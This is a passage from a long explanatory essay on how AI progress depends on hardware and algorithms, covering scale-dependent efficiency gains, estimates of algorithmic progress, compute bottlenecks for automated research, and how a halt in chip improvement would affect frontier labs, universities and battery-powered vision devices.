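loss − 1.9 = A / (training compute)^α.

No model can get the loss below 1.9, because text is never fully predictable. A is 86.2 and α is 0.093 for the transformer, while A is 39.7 and α is 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger α means the loss falls faster as computation increases.

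The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The fitted curves imply that every tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute multiplies this ratio by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. The components that researchers added to the transformer after 2017 had no such effect, since its α was almost the same without them (0.089) as with them.

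Another improvement that depends on scale is a better way to divide computation between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and others recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. With 100 times as much computation, the model would grow 29-fold and the training text only 3.5-fold. In 2022, Hoffmann and others found that both should grow about tenfold, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. The two rules work about equally well at the scales Kaplan's group tested, but the older one wastes more computation as scale increases.

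Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The last column gives each change's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | |

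The two scale-dependent improvements make up 88% of the total. Better data or many small inventions might explain the remaining 6.5-fold difference from Ho's 22,000.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. However, their figure leaves out better text and better ways of splitting it, because they consider those estimates too uncertain. Including both would raise the gain to about 100-fold. Hardware also no longer improves 32-fold in a decade. At the recent rate of 30% a year, its price-performance improves about 14-fold.

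### Progress measured from an old starting point

Suppose that a laboratory trains the same transformer design every year, each time with 4.1 times as much computation as the year before, and that nobody invents anything. The design includes a mixture of experts, which makes it twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale, so its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays the same. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM still improves by about 63% a year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale.

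Both measurements are correct, but measuring from the LSTM shows rapid algorithmic progress even when a laboratory has only bought more chips. That progress would end as soon as computing power stopped growing, so even a perfectly steady trend measured from an old model doesn't guarantee any improvement on today's models.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, uses an earlier version of Gundlach's results, which put the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold. Forethought calculates that if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven.

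A doubling every 13 months is still much faster than Moore's law, but almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer. Another invention with that large an effect could come next year or in twenty years. Without one, efficiency at fixed compute would take much longer than 13 months to double.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in Gundlach's experiments had 29 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for the vision model DINOv3. Extrapolating from models this small to those of 2023 means extending the curves over about five powers of ten. If the difference between the two α values were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. The higher figure exceeds the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but most of the gain still depends on scale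 in both cases.

The comparison may also be biased against the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and few have tried to do the same with LSTMs. Better settings might give the LSTM a larger α and shrink the transformer's lead.

However, Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much of the progress depends on scale, because they treat the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale, though they disagree about its size. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

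We can't conclude much about computer vision from this. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold reduction in the training compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, and that reduction was achievable at AlexNet's scale or below. Vision may have had more easy improvements left in 2012, or methods that depend on scale may have mattered less, although the vision transformer seems to need scale.

### Newer estimates

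Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of capability falls. They include 2025 estimates by Ho and others at Epoch AI, by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The last row of the table gives the post's overall guess.

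| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and others at Epoch AI, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some cover 95% of the probability and others 80%. The range for the 2024 estimate is wider than the original because it comes from updated data. The ranges are wide mainly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. Comparing two individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain over a year.

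The statistical methods have weaknesses too. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the measured yearly growth as much as nine times too high.

*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and others, also estimates algorithmic progress at about 3× a year, by dividing the fall in hardware prices out of the fall in open models' prices. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that this figure describes the cost of using models, while the other estimates describe the cost of training them. It attributes the falling cost of use mostly to distilling larger models into smaller ones. The two 3× figures therefore agree mostly by coincidence.

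### Better data

If efficiency improved 10× a year, language models would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two designs are fairly similar. One explanation is that efficiency gains depend on scale, and another is that models are now trained on much better data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the improvement that computation doesn't explain.

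Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and collections, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times as much computation, and switching to the newer recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. Together, the two changes multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, which is a doubling every 18 months, or about a 15-fold gain in six years. This is the most direct evidence of what researchers can achieve without more computation, though it is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate effects would give.

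Large models may gain less from better training text. A small model has little room for useless information, so choosing its text carefully helps a lot. A large model can take in almost everything and may do worse if strict selection leaves it with too little text. Most of the text collections in the experiment also came from the same large archive of web pages, and selecting the best pages from it doesn't create new ones.

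Models can generate additional training text, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can save a great deal of computation. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of a larger model, BERT, and took about 3% as much computation to train. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities, but the larger model has to be trained first. It is much less clear how far distillation can help the most capable models improve when nobody can afford to train a larger one.

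None of these figures fully covers post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. According to Patel and Han, much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Because a model has to succeed sometimes to learn this way, Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scale, but no one has measured this cleanly.

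### Research needs computing power too

Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models. The other 90% went to experiments and other training runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

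Small experiments can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work well at small scale but fail at large scale. Conversely, an invention whose benefits grow with scale may look like a minor improvement, or even a step backwards, in a small experiment, so a laboratory without enough computing power might discard it.

Researchers could respond to a shortage of computing power by planning experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, additional work by researchers can make up for the missing computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

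Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared each company's computing power per employee with its wages relative to the price of computing power from 2014 to 2024. When computing became 1% cheaper relative to wages, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. This gives a σ of 2.58, so companies can use researchers in place of computing power quite easily.

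They then counted how many experiments resembling the latest models a company could run, instead of measuring its raw computing power, because each such experiment needs more computing power as the models grow. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

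The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The estimate in Cunningham's paper implies that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for research as for training in the same year. The two sources probably define research differently, but a 27-fold discrepancy still makes these figures unreliable for estimation.

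If computing power stopped growing altogether, the largest models would stop growing too. Experiments would stop needing more computing power, so a laboratory could keep running the same number every year. But the same amount of research may produce less progress each year.

If doubling the total amount of research ever done doubles algorithmic efficiency, and research effort has tripled every year, then total research and efficiency both double every 7.6 months. The first assumption is roughly in the middle of the uncertain estimates that Epoch AI reports, and the second is similar to the recent growth in staff and chips at leading laboratories. Because effort grows so quickly under these assumptions, all past research at any moment equals only about 11 months of work at the current rate.

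If research effort stopped growing, efficiency would double after 11 months, again after another 22, and again after another 44. Three doublings would take more than six years instead of under two. This is a pessimistic case, because slower chips wouldn't stop laboratories from hiring people or buying more machines. But it shows why the rate of algorithmic progress seen while research effort grew rapidly may not last once that growth ends.

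### Can AI systems do the research?

AI systems might do the extra research, and each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run more of these systems, or better ones. In principle, progress could then speed up without more hardware, a possibility called a software intelligence explosion.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small test of how much faster training can get on fixed hardware. People compete to train a language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. *Aster* (2026) reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, a 28-fold speedup. Some of this probably came from using the chips more fully rather than from needing fewer operations. But the contest also produced Muon, a training method later used for the large language model Kimi K2, so ideas from tiny experiments sometimes work at large scale.

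Humans had made nearly all of that progress by the time of the report. Three AI systems had improved the record, by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The last improvement, by the system Aster, took only eight attempts and came from handling data in memory more efficiently and avoiding repeated calculations. AI systems have become more capable since then, so these figures from early 2026 are a poor guide to what comes next.

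Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help with AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or people. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs.

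Below 15%, better AI still helps research, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With fixed inputs, progress would continue at a falling rate. The 9% is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the figure is rising, and don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

Even after that, the acceleration might be brief. AI does best at work whose results are quick to check, such as making a program run faster. If such work affects half the cost of training, eliminating that half would only double efficiency, and further progress would depend on the other half.

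Better data could compensate for the shortage of computing power. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many past improvements in training text simply by trying them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. According to the Epoch post, computing power will probably be a strong limit, but not strong enough to rule out an explosion.

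Scale dependence also leaves the dispute open. It suggests that past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which makes an explosion less likely. But as Forethought argues, today's much larger computers may have opened up methods that earlier researchers couldn't have discovered. If so, past progress at small scale is a poor guide to what AI researchers could find now, even if computing power stopped growing.

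### Does scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Economic incentives give a reason to expect algorithms to improve faster when hardware progress slows. As long as computing power keeps getting cheaper, a laboratory can often wait for better chips instead of making its programs more efficient. If chips stop improving, saving computation becomes more valuable, so more people should work on it.

In other fields, better algorithms can help as much as faster hardware. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. In a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, 30 to 43% improved faster than Moore's law on problems of moderate size, while many others hardly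 improved. These results don't show whether a shortage of hardware caused the progress.

The experience of Chinese AI laboratories is a closer test of whether better algorithms can make up for slower hardware. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so they have had a stronger reason than their American rivals to save computation. One of them, DeepSeek, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, within months and with less training compute.

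But ordinary progress explains part of this. If efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold a year, a company that finishes six months later needs only 32 to 58% as much computation, whether or not anyone restricts its chips. American companies also became more efficient without such restrictions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from such comparisons that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. To credit the export controls, one would have to show that Chinese laboratories improved faster than this.

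Chinese laboratories can also learn from stronger foreign models, by reading about their methods and by distillation. Epoch AI thinks distillation may have contributed a lot to DeepSeek's success, although it notes an argument that distillation can't fully explain how Chinese models have been catching up. If hardware slowed down everywhere, there would be no better-equipped laboratories to learn from. The restrictions also left Chinese companies with less computing power than they wanted, which is very different from computing power that doesn't grow. The restrictions didn't turn these companies away from experiments either. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that they devote about as large a share of their research computing to experiments as OpenAI does.

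The Chinese experience is good evidence that a laboratory with fewer chips can stay close to the leaders, but weak evidence that the leaders would advance as quickly if everyone had fewer chips.

### How much faster algorithms would have to improve

If manufacturing processes stopped improving, better algorithms would have to replace the 10 to 41% a year that those improvements add to chip speed. If efficiency at fixed compute improves 1.57-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, it doubles every 18 months. To make up for the lost chip speed as well, it would have to improve 1.73-fold a year (doubling every 15 months) at the low end of that range, or 2.21-fold a year (doubling every ten and a half months) at the high end.

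The first of these is a modest increase, and automated research or another invention like the transformer could easily provide it. But scarcity alone has not been shown to produce even that much, and slower hardware would mean fewer or smaller experiments for the same budget.

Without such a speed-up, algorithms would keep halving the compute needed for a given result every 18 months, which is Patel and Han's pace. If hardware stopped doubling every two years and spending stayed flat, progress would then take 75% longer.

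## Who would slow down first

If transistor density stopped growing, some parts of AI would slow down much more than others. Progress would probably slow first for vision programs on phones, cameras, drones and cars, because these devices have a fixed supply of power. University groups, which mostly have tight budgets, would be next. The largest AI companies would slow down last, as long as they can keep buying more chips.

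On the low estimate, new manufacturing processes make chips 10% faster each year. Without that gain, a frontier company (one that trains the most powerful models) would double its training compute every 6.2 months instead of every 5.8. Limits on money, electricity and chip supply would slow it down sooner.

A group with a fixed budget can gain computing power only through better price-performance, so losing the same 10% would cut the growth of its computing power from 30% to 18% a year. Doubling it would then take more than four years instead of 2.6. On the high estimate, in which the manufacturing process accounts for all recent gains in chip speed, the group's computing power would stop growing, while the company's would still triple every year.

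### University groups

Most academic researchers have only a few GPUs. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), and found that they could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A machine with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years.

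Other surveys had similar results. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the language researchers who responded, some of whom worked in industry, had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and 2.2% had 1,000 or more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs in papers about foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. The true median may be higher, because when the group compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, 46% of the authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

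Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out what such a group can train. They timed a few training steps on each kind of GPU and extrapolated to the full run. The table gives their results for two image models, a vision transformer (325 million adjustable values) and ConvNeXt (390 million).

| Hardware | Days to train the vision transformer | Days to train ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | 45 | 49 |
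| 4 A100s | 14 | 16 |
| 2 H100s | 14 | 16 |
| 4 H100s | 7 | 8 |

A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000, and two H100s cost about $60,000, so one new generation of chips cut the price of the same experiment by 29%. A university group would lose such savings if price-performance stopped improving.

It could still gain from better software, at least once. Khandelwal and colleagues searched for the best combination of existing methods, such as ways to use less memory, and trained a family of language models 4.3 times as fast on average as with default settings. Price-performance improving at 30% a year would take five and a half years to provide the same gain.

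University groups may also have room to speed up, because many of them use old chips. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the GPUs named in papers from three leading language-processing conferences, including papers from industry. The median paper's hardware rose from a peak of 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is exactly what four A100s, released in 2020, provide. If new chips stopped improving, many groups could still double their speed by moving to the 2022 H100. But old chips get cheaper partly because better ones replace them, so the upgrade might take longer than it does now.

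The median rose 14-fold in five years, more than price-performance alone can explain. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed a dollar buys in Nvidia's data-center GPUs grew 40.8% a year, or 5.5-fold in five years. Researchers also used more GPUs per project, although only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more. Budgets are therefore not strictly fixed, but training compute at the frontier grew much faster, about 1,260-fold over a similar period.

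Poorer departments come closest to having a fixed budget. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. Shared national computers help, but researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the time on them from 2014 to 2023. The current grant for ACCESS, the American program that allocates this time, ends in 2027. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent national AI resource.

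Groups with much less computing power tend to have only somewhat less influence. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90% of the total computing capability but 27 to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and other differences, they found that papers with ten times the capability ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. The small difference may partly reflect the questions researchers choose, since a group with four GPUs is unlikely to attempt a project that needs 4,000.

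### Devices with a fixed supply of power

Electricity is a small part of what a university pays for computing. At 2023 American industrial prices, running an H100 at full power for five years would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip. Energy matters far more for a drone or a phone, because battery capacity and the amount of heat a small case can shed limit how much computation the device can do.

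Koomey's law describes how quickly that limit has moved. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues observed that the number of computations a computer does per joule doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. According to Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016), efficiency at full output rose more than ten-billion-fold between the mid-1940s and 2000.

Gains in energy efficiency then slowed, for much the same reason that Dennard scaling ended: engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD reexamined the data in 2016 and found that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. Over a decade, the old rate multiplies efficiency by 83 and the newer one by 14.

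These figures are for computers working at full speed. Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reports faster progress from 2008 to 2016 in "typical use", which includes the long periods when a device is idle or asleep. A doorbell camera that wakes up when something moves benefits from this much more than a drone that has to watch for obstacles throughout its flight.

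Suppose a camera has 5 watts for its vision chip, and the chip does 2 trillion operations per joule. The chip can then do 10 trillion operations a second. If its neural network needs 1 trillion operations per frame, the camera processes 10 frames a second. To reach 30, the chip has to become three times as efficient, which takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 doublings. That is about 2.5 years at the old rate and 4.1 years at the slower one. If efficiency stopped improving, the camera would stay at 10 frames a second until someone gave it a smaller network.

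A network that needs a third of the operations would solve the problem immediately. Training efficiency has improved quickly, but this is a poor guide to how soon such a network will arrive, because much of the improvement came from needing fewer passes through the training images, which doesn't help a camera. In Hernandez and Brown's comparison, the largest reduction in operations per image was 5.5-fold, from AlexNet in 2012 to ShuffleNet v2 in 2018. That is a halving every 2.4 years, about as fast as chips have improved under the slower version of Koomey's law.

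Distillation can produce a much bigger saving at once. One distilled version of DINOv3 has about 300 million adjustable values instead of 6.7 billion, and performs almost as well on many tasks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and does roughly two operations per adjustable value for each patch. With 196 patches, the large model needs about 2.6 trillion operations per image and the small one 0.12 trillion. At full utilisation, the 5-watt camera could run the large model at just under 4 frames a second and the small one at 85. If chip efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, the same speedup from better chips would take almost 12 years.

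Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches, which would cut the small model's speed to about 21 frames a second.

### How far silicon can still improve

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most that ordinary silicon chips could ever do per joule. A chip uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. In simplified form, their model is

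energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²),

where N is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, Q is the energy of one switch, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire per transistor and V is the voltage.

They chose a wide range for each quantity. N runs from 30, for a bare circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers, to 3,000, which allows for the circuits that control it. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6, and the wire per transistor could shrink from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190. For Q they started from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the heat a computer gives off when it erases one bit, and allowed 10 to 100 times that much energy, or more, so that the chip would work reliably.

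The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers if energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule with 16-bit numbers, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement. The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five, so the true limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. At one doubling every 2.6 years, a 200-fold improvement would take 20 years from the H100's launch in 2022.

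Some of that improvement depends on density, because transistors closer together need shorter wires. In the middle of the ranges, wires use about as much energy as transistors, and the wire per transistor is 49 nanometres long. If density stopped growing and that length stayed at 240 nanometres, each operation would take about three times as much energy, and the possible improvement would fall from 200-fold to roughly 70-fold. Even 70-fold is optimistic, because smaller transistors also take less energy to switch.

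Devices could therefore still improve a good deal after density stops growing, but the gains would have to come from lower voltages and simpler circuits, and voltage has been hard to lower for twenty years. The estimate also leaves out less conventional designs, such as reversible computers, which would recover most of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat.

### The fast lane and the slow lane

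The chip a program runs on also matters. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue that computing is splitting into a "fast lane" of applications that get powerful specialised chips and a "slow lane" of applications that must use general-purpose processors, which are improving less and less.

They blame the breakdown of Moore's law. In an earlier brief with the same title, Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which better and cheaper general-purpose processors attracted more customers, whose money paid for the next improvement. When customers leave for specialised chips, the cycle reverses. General-purpose processors bring in less money and improve more slowly, which gives other customers a reason to leave.

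Slow progress in general-purpose processors encourages specialisation because a specialised chip keeps its speed advantage for longer. Suppose a company designs a chip that runs its program ten times as fast as a general-purpose processor. If general-purpose processors double in speed every two years, they catch up in 6.6 years, and the company has to recover its design costs before then. If they improve by 3% a year, the rate reported for 2018, they take 78 years to catch up.

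Nvidia's GPUs fit this account surprisingly well, because the same product line serves both AI and scientific simulation. AI programs can use numbers with 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need 64. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, on data-center GPUs with few 64-bit circuits, 64-bit speed per dollar grew by 4.9% a year, compared with 40.8% for 16-bit speed. At those rates, speed per dollar doubles in 14 years for 64-bit arithmetic and in two years for 16-bit. Nvidia's best GPUs have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic since 2022.

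The 16-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's best GPUs doubled every 1.57 years, so on this measure AI has kept up the original pace of Koomey's law. Much of the gain came from adding circuits for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and for multiplying blocks of numbers in 2017, which Nvidia can't repeat. Memory bandwidth per dollar improved more slowly, by less than 8% a year, which matters to a university group whose programs spend much of their time waiting for data.

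These figures don't prove that the slowdown of Moore's law caused the split, because demand for AI would have drawn investment into specialised chips anyway. But the split affects which vision devices would slow down first. A phone maker can afford to design its own vision chip, while the maker of a few thousand inspection drones has to buy one already on the market.

### When small developers catch up

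Small developers can catch up with large ones to some extent, because better hardware and published algorithms help everyone. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Both developers' loss, or prediction error, approaches the same floor, and the excess above it is proportional to (effective compute)^(−0.155).

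The large developer pulls ahead at first. But extra computation reduces the loss by less and less, and the small developer keeps improving, so the gap in loss peaks and then shrinks. With these growth rates, the peak comes after 3.3 years. If hardware stopped improving and nothing else changed, the peak would come after 4.1 years and be about a fifth larger. After ten years the gap would be 17% of the excess loss they both started with, instead of 10%. The gap would take almost four more years to shrink to 10%.

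There is little evidence that real models follow this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap commercial language models had come closer to the best ones on a knowledge test. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the conclusion also depends on how one measures ability. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. If both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, any measure with a maximum is meek, because the small developer approaches the same maximum later. A measure without a maximum is usually meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which itself grows extremely slowly.

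Test accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a large model's lead over a small one shrinks as both approach that limit, but there is no limit to the length of task a system can finish. If each step fails independently with probability ε, a system has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/ε steps without a mistake. Suppose a small model fails on 1% of steps and a large one on 0.1%, so that they can finish about 69 and 690 steps. Some years later, the small model fails on 0.1% and the large one on 0.001%. The difference in their error rates has shrunk from 0.9 to about 0.1 percentage points, but the small model can now finish about 690 steps and the large one about 69,000.

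The same thing can happen in computer vision. A small developer's model may eventually label photographs almost as accurately as the best one. But the important measure for a self-driving car is how far it goes between dangerous mistakes, and the large developer's lead on that measure could keep growing.

Some tasks need only a fixed level of ability, which a small developer can reach by waiting for hardware and algorithms to improve. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. Slower hardware progress makes the wait longer. Suppose an ability takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as a small developer can afford today. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, the developer can afford it in 5.1 years, or in 6.7 if hardware stops improving. If algorithms improve only 1.57-fold a year, as in Patel and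 Han's experiment at fixed compute, a halt in hardware progress lengthens the wait from 8.8 years to 15.

That slower rate may be more realistic for small developers, because some of the best algorithms help mainly at large scale and large companies can keep their improvements secret. Fogelson and colleagues point out that small developers still catch up on meek measures if the progress they share in is slow, but not if it stops.

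Slower hardware progress does not change the large developer's relative lead on a measure such as task length, because it holds both developers back by the same factor. If the number of steps a model can manage grows as compute^0.155, the ratio of the large developer's step count to the other's grows by 22% a year whether or not chips improve, since only the difference in spending affects it.

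## How researchers regard hardware they do not control

Most AI researchers take the chips on sale as given and plan their work around them. In a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers, a majority strongly agreed that computing power had driven the past decade's progress, but they cited skilled people and data more often than computing power as limits on their own projects. The survey had no question about what would happen if chips stopped improving, and researchers who have written about that disagree.

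A person can forecast a trend, adapt their plans to it, influence its speed or direction, or control it by deciding where it goes. People often do one of these without the others. Lohn and Musser forecast the cost of training runs without affecting it. People who bought graphics cards for video games influenced which chips AI researchers could use, but they weren't forecasting anything about AI. Gordon Moore both forecast the trend and influenced it, because the industry adopted his forecast as a target. Nobody controls the trend. TSMC probably comes closest, but it depends on physics, its suppliers and what its customers will pay.

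Most researchers only adapt, and they do so in quite different ways.

### Waiting for faster chips

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced AlexNet in their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They write that the memory on their GPUs and the time they were willing to spend on training limited the size of the network. Their experiments suggested that the results "can be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

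According to Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, more computation alone would have made AlexNet considerably more accurate, but its training images would have limited how accurate it could get, so the bigger datasets mattered too.

Waiting for the field's results to improve is different from delaying a particular experiment, which rarely pays. Suppose that a training run would take T years on today's chips, that the speed a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that a researcher waits w years before buying the chips. The result then arrives after

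w + T / 2^(w/2) years.

If chip speed doubles every two years, a researcher finishes soonest by starting at once when the run would take less than 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, years on current hardware. AlexNet's run took less than a week. A network that needed a thousand times as much computation would have taken 15 years on the same two GPUs. Waiting 4.8 years and then training for 2.9 would deliver that result soonest, after 7.7 years. If chips stopped improving, waiting would not help and the run would take the full 15 years.

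Researchers could also get more GPUs, as those in computer vision did. Lohn and Musser write that researchers in image classification quickly realised that more computing power reliably gave better results. These researchers trained on more chips at once instead of waiting for a single chip to become fast enough.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also worked to get more from the hardware they had. They wrote their own fast GPU code for the network's main operation. Because one GPU had just 3 gigabytes of memory, they split the network across two, which exchanged data only at certain layers. The split network's top-1 error was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a one-GPU network with half as many filters in each image-processing layer.

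Krizhevsky and colleagues also changed the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input x. The usual function, tanh(x), levels off when x is large, which slows learning. They used max(0, x), which doesn't level off, and a small test network trained six times as fast. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take more than five years to provide the same speed-up. The gain varies between networks, but they write that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without this change.

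So even the best-known advice to wait came from people who were getting a lot more out of the chips they had. Waiting also depends on other people's work, and a laboratory that only waits has no plan for when chipmakers run out of improvements.

### Betting on cheaper computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, bases his advice about which methods to study on the expectation of faster chips. He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", meaning search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning from data. The ultimate reason he gives is Moore's law, or more generally the exponentially falling cost of computation.

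Computing power changes little during a single research project, so researchers tend to design programs as if it were constant. Under that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, and Sutton adds that it is satisfying. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, computation becomes much cheaper. General methods can use the extra computation, while programs built on human knowledge are often too complicated to benefit much from it.

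Suppose built-in knowledge makes a program as good as a general one that uses ten times as much computation. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the general program catches up in 6.6 years. At the recent improvement of 30% a year, catching up takes 8.8 years. If the cost stops falling and budgets stay flat, the general program never catches up.

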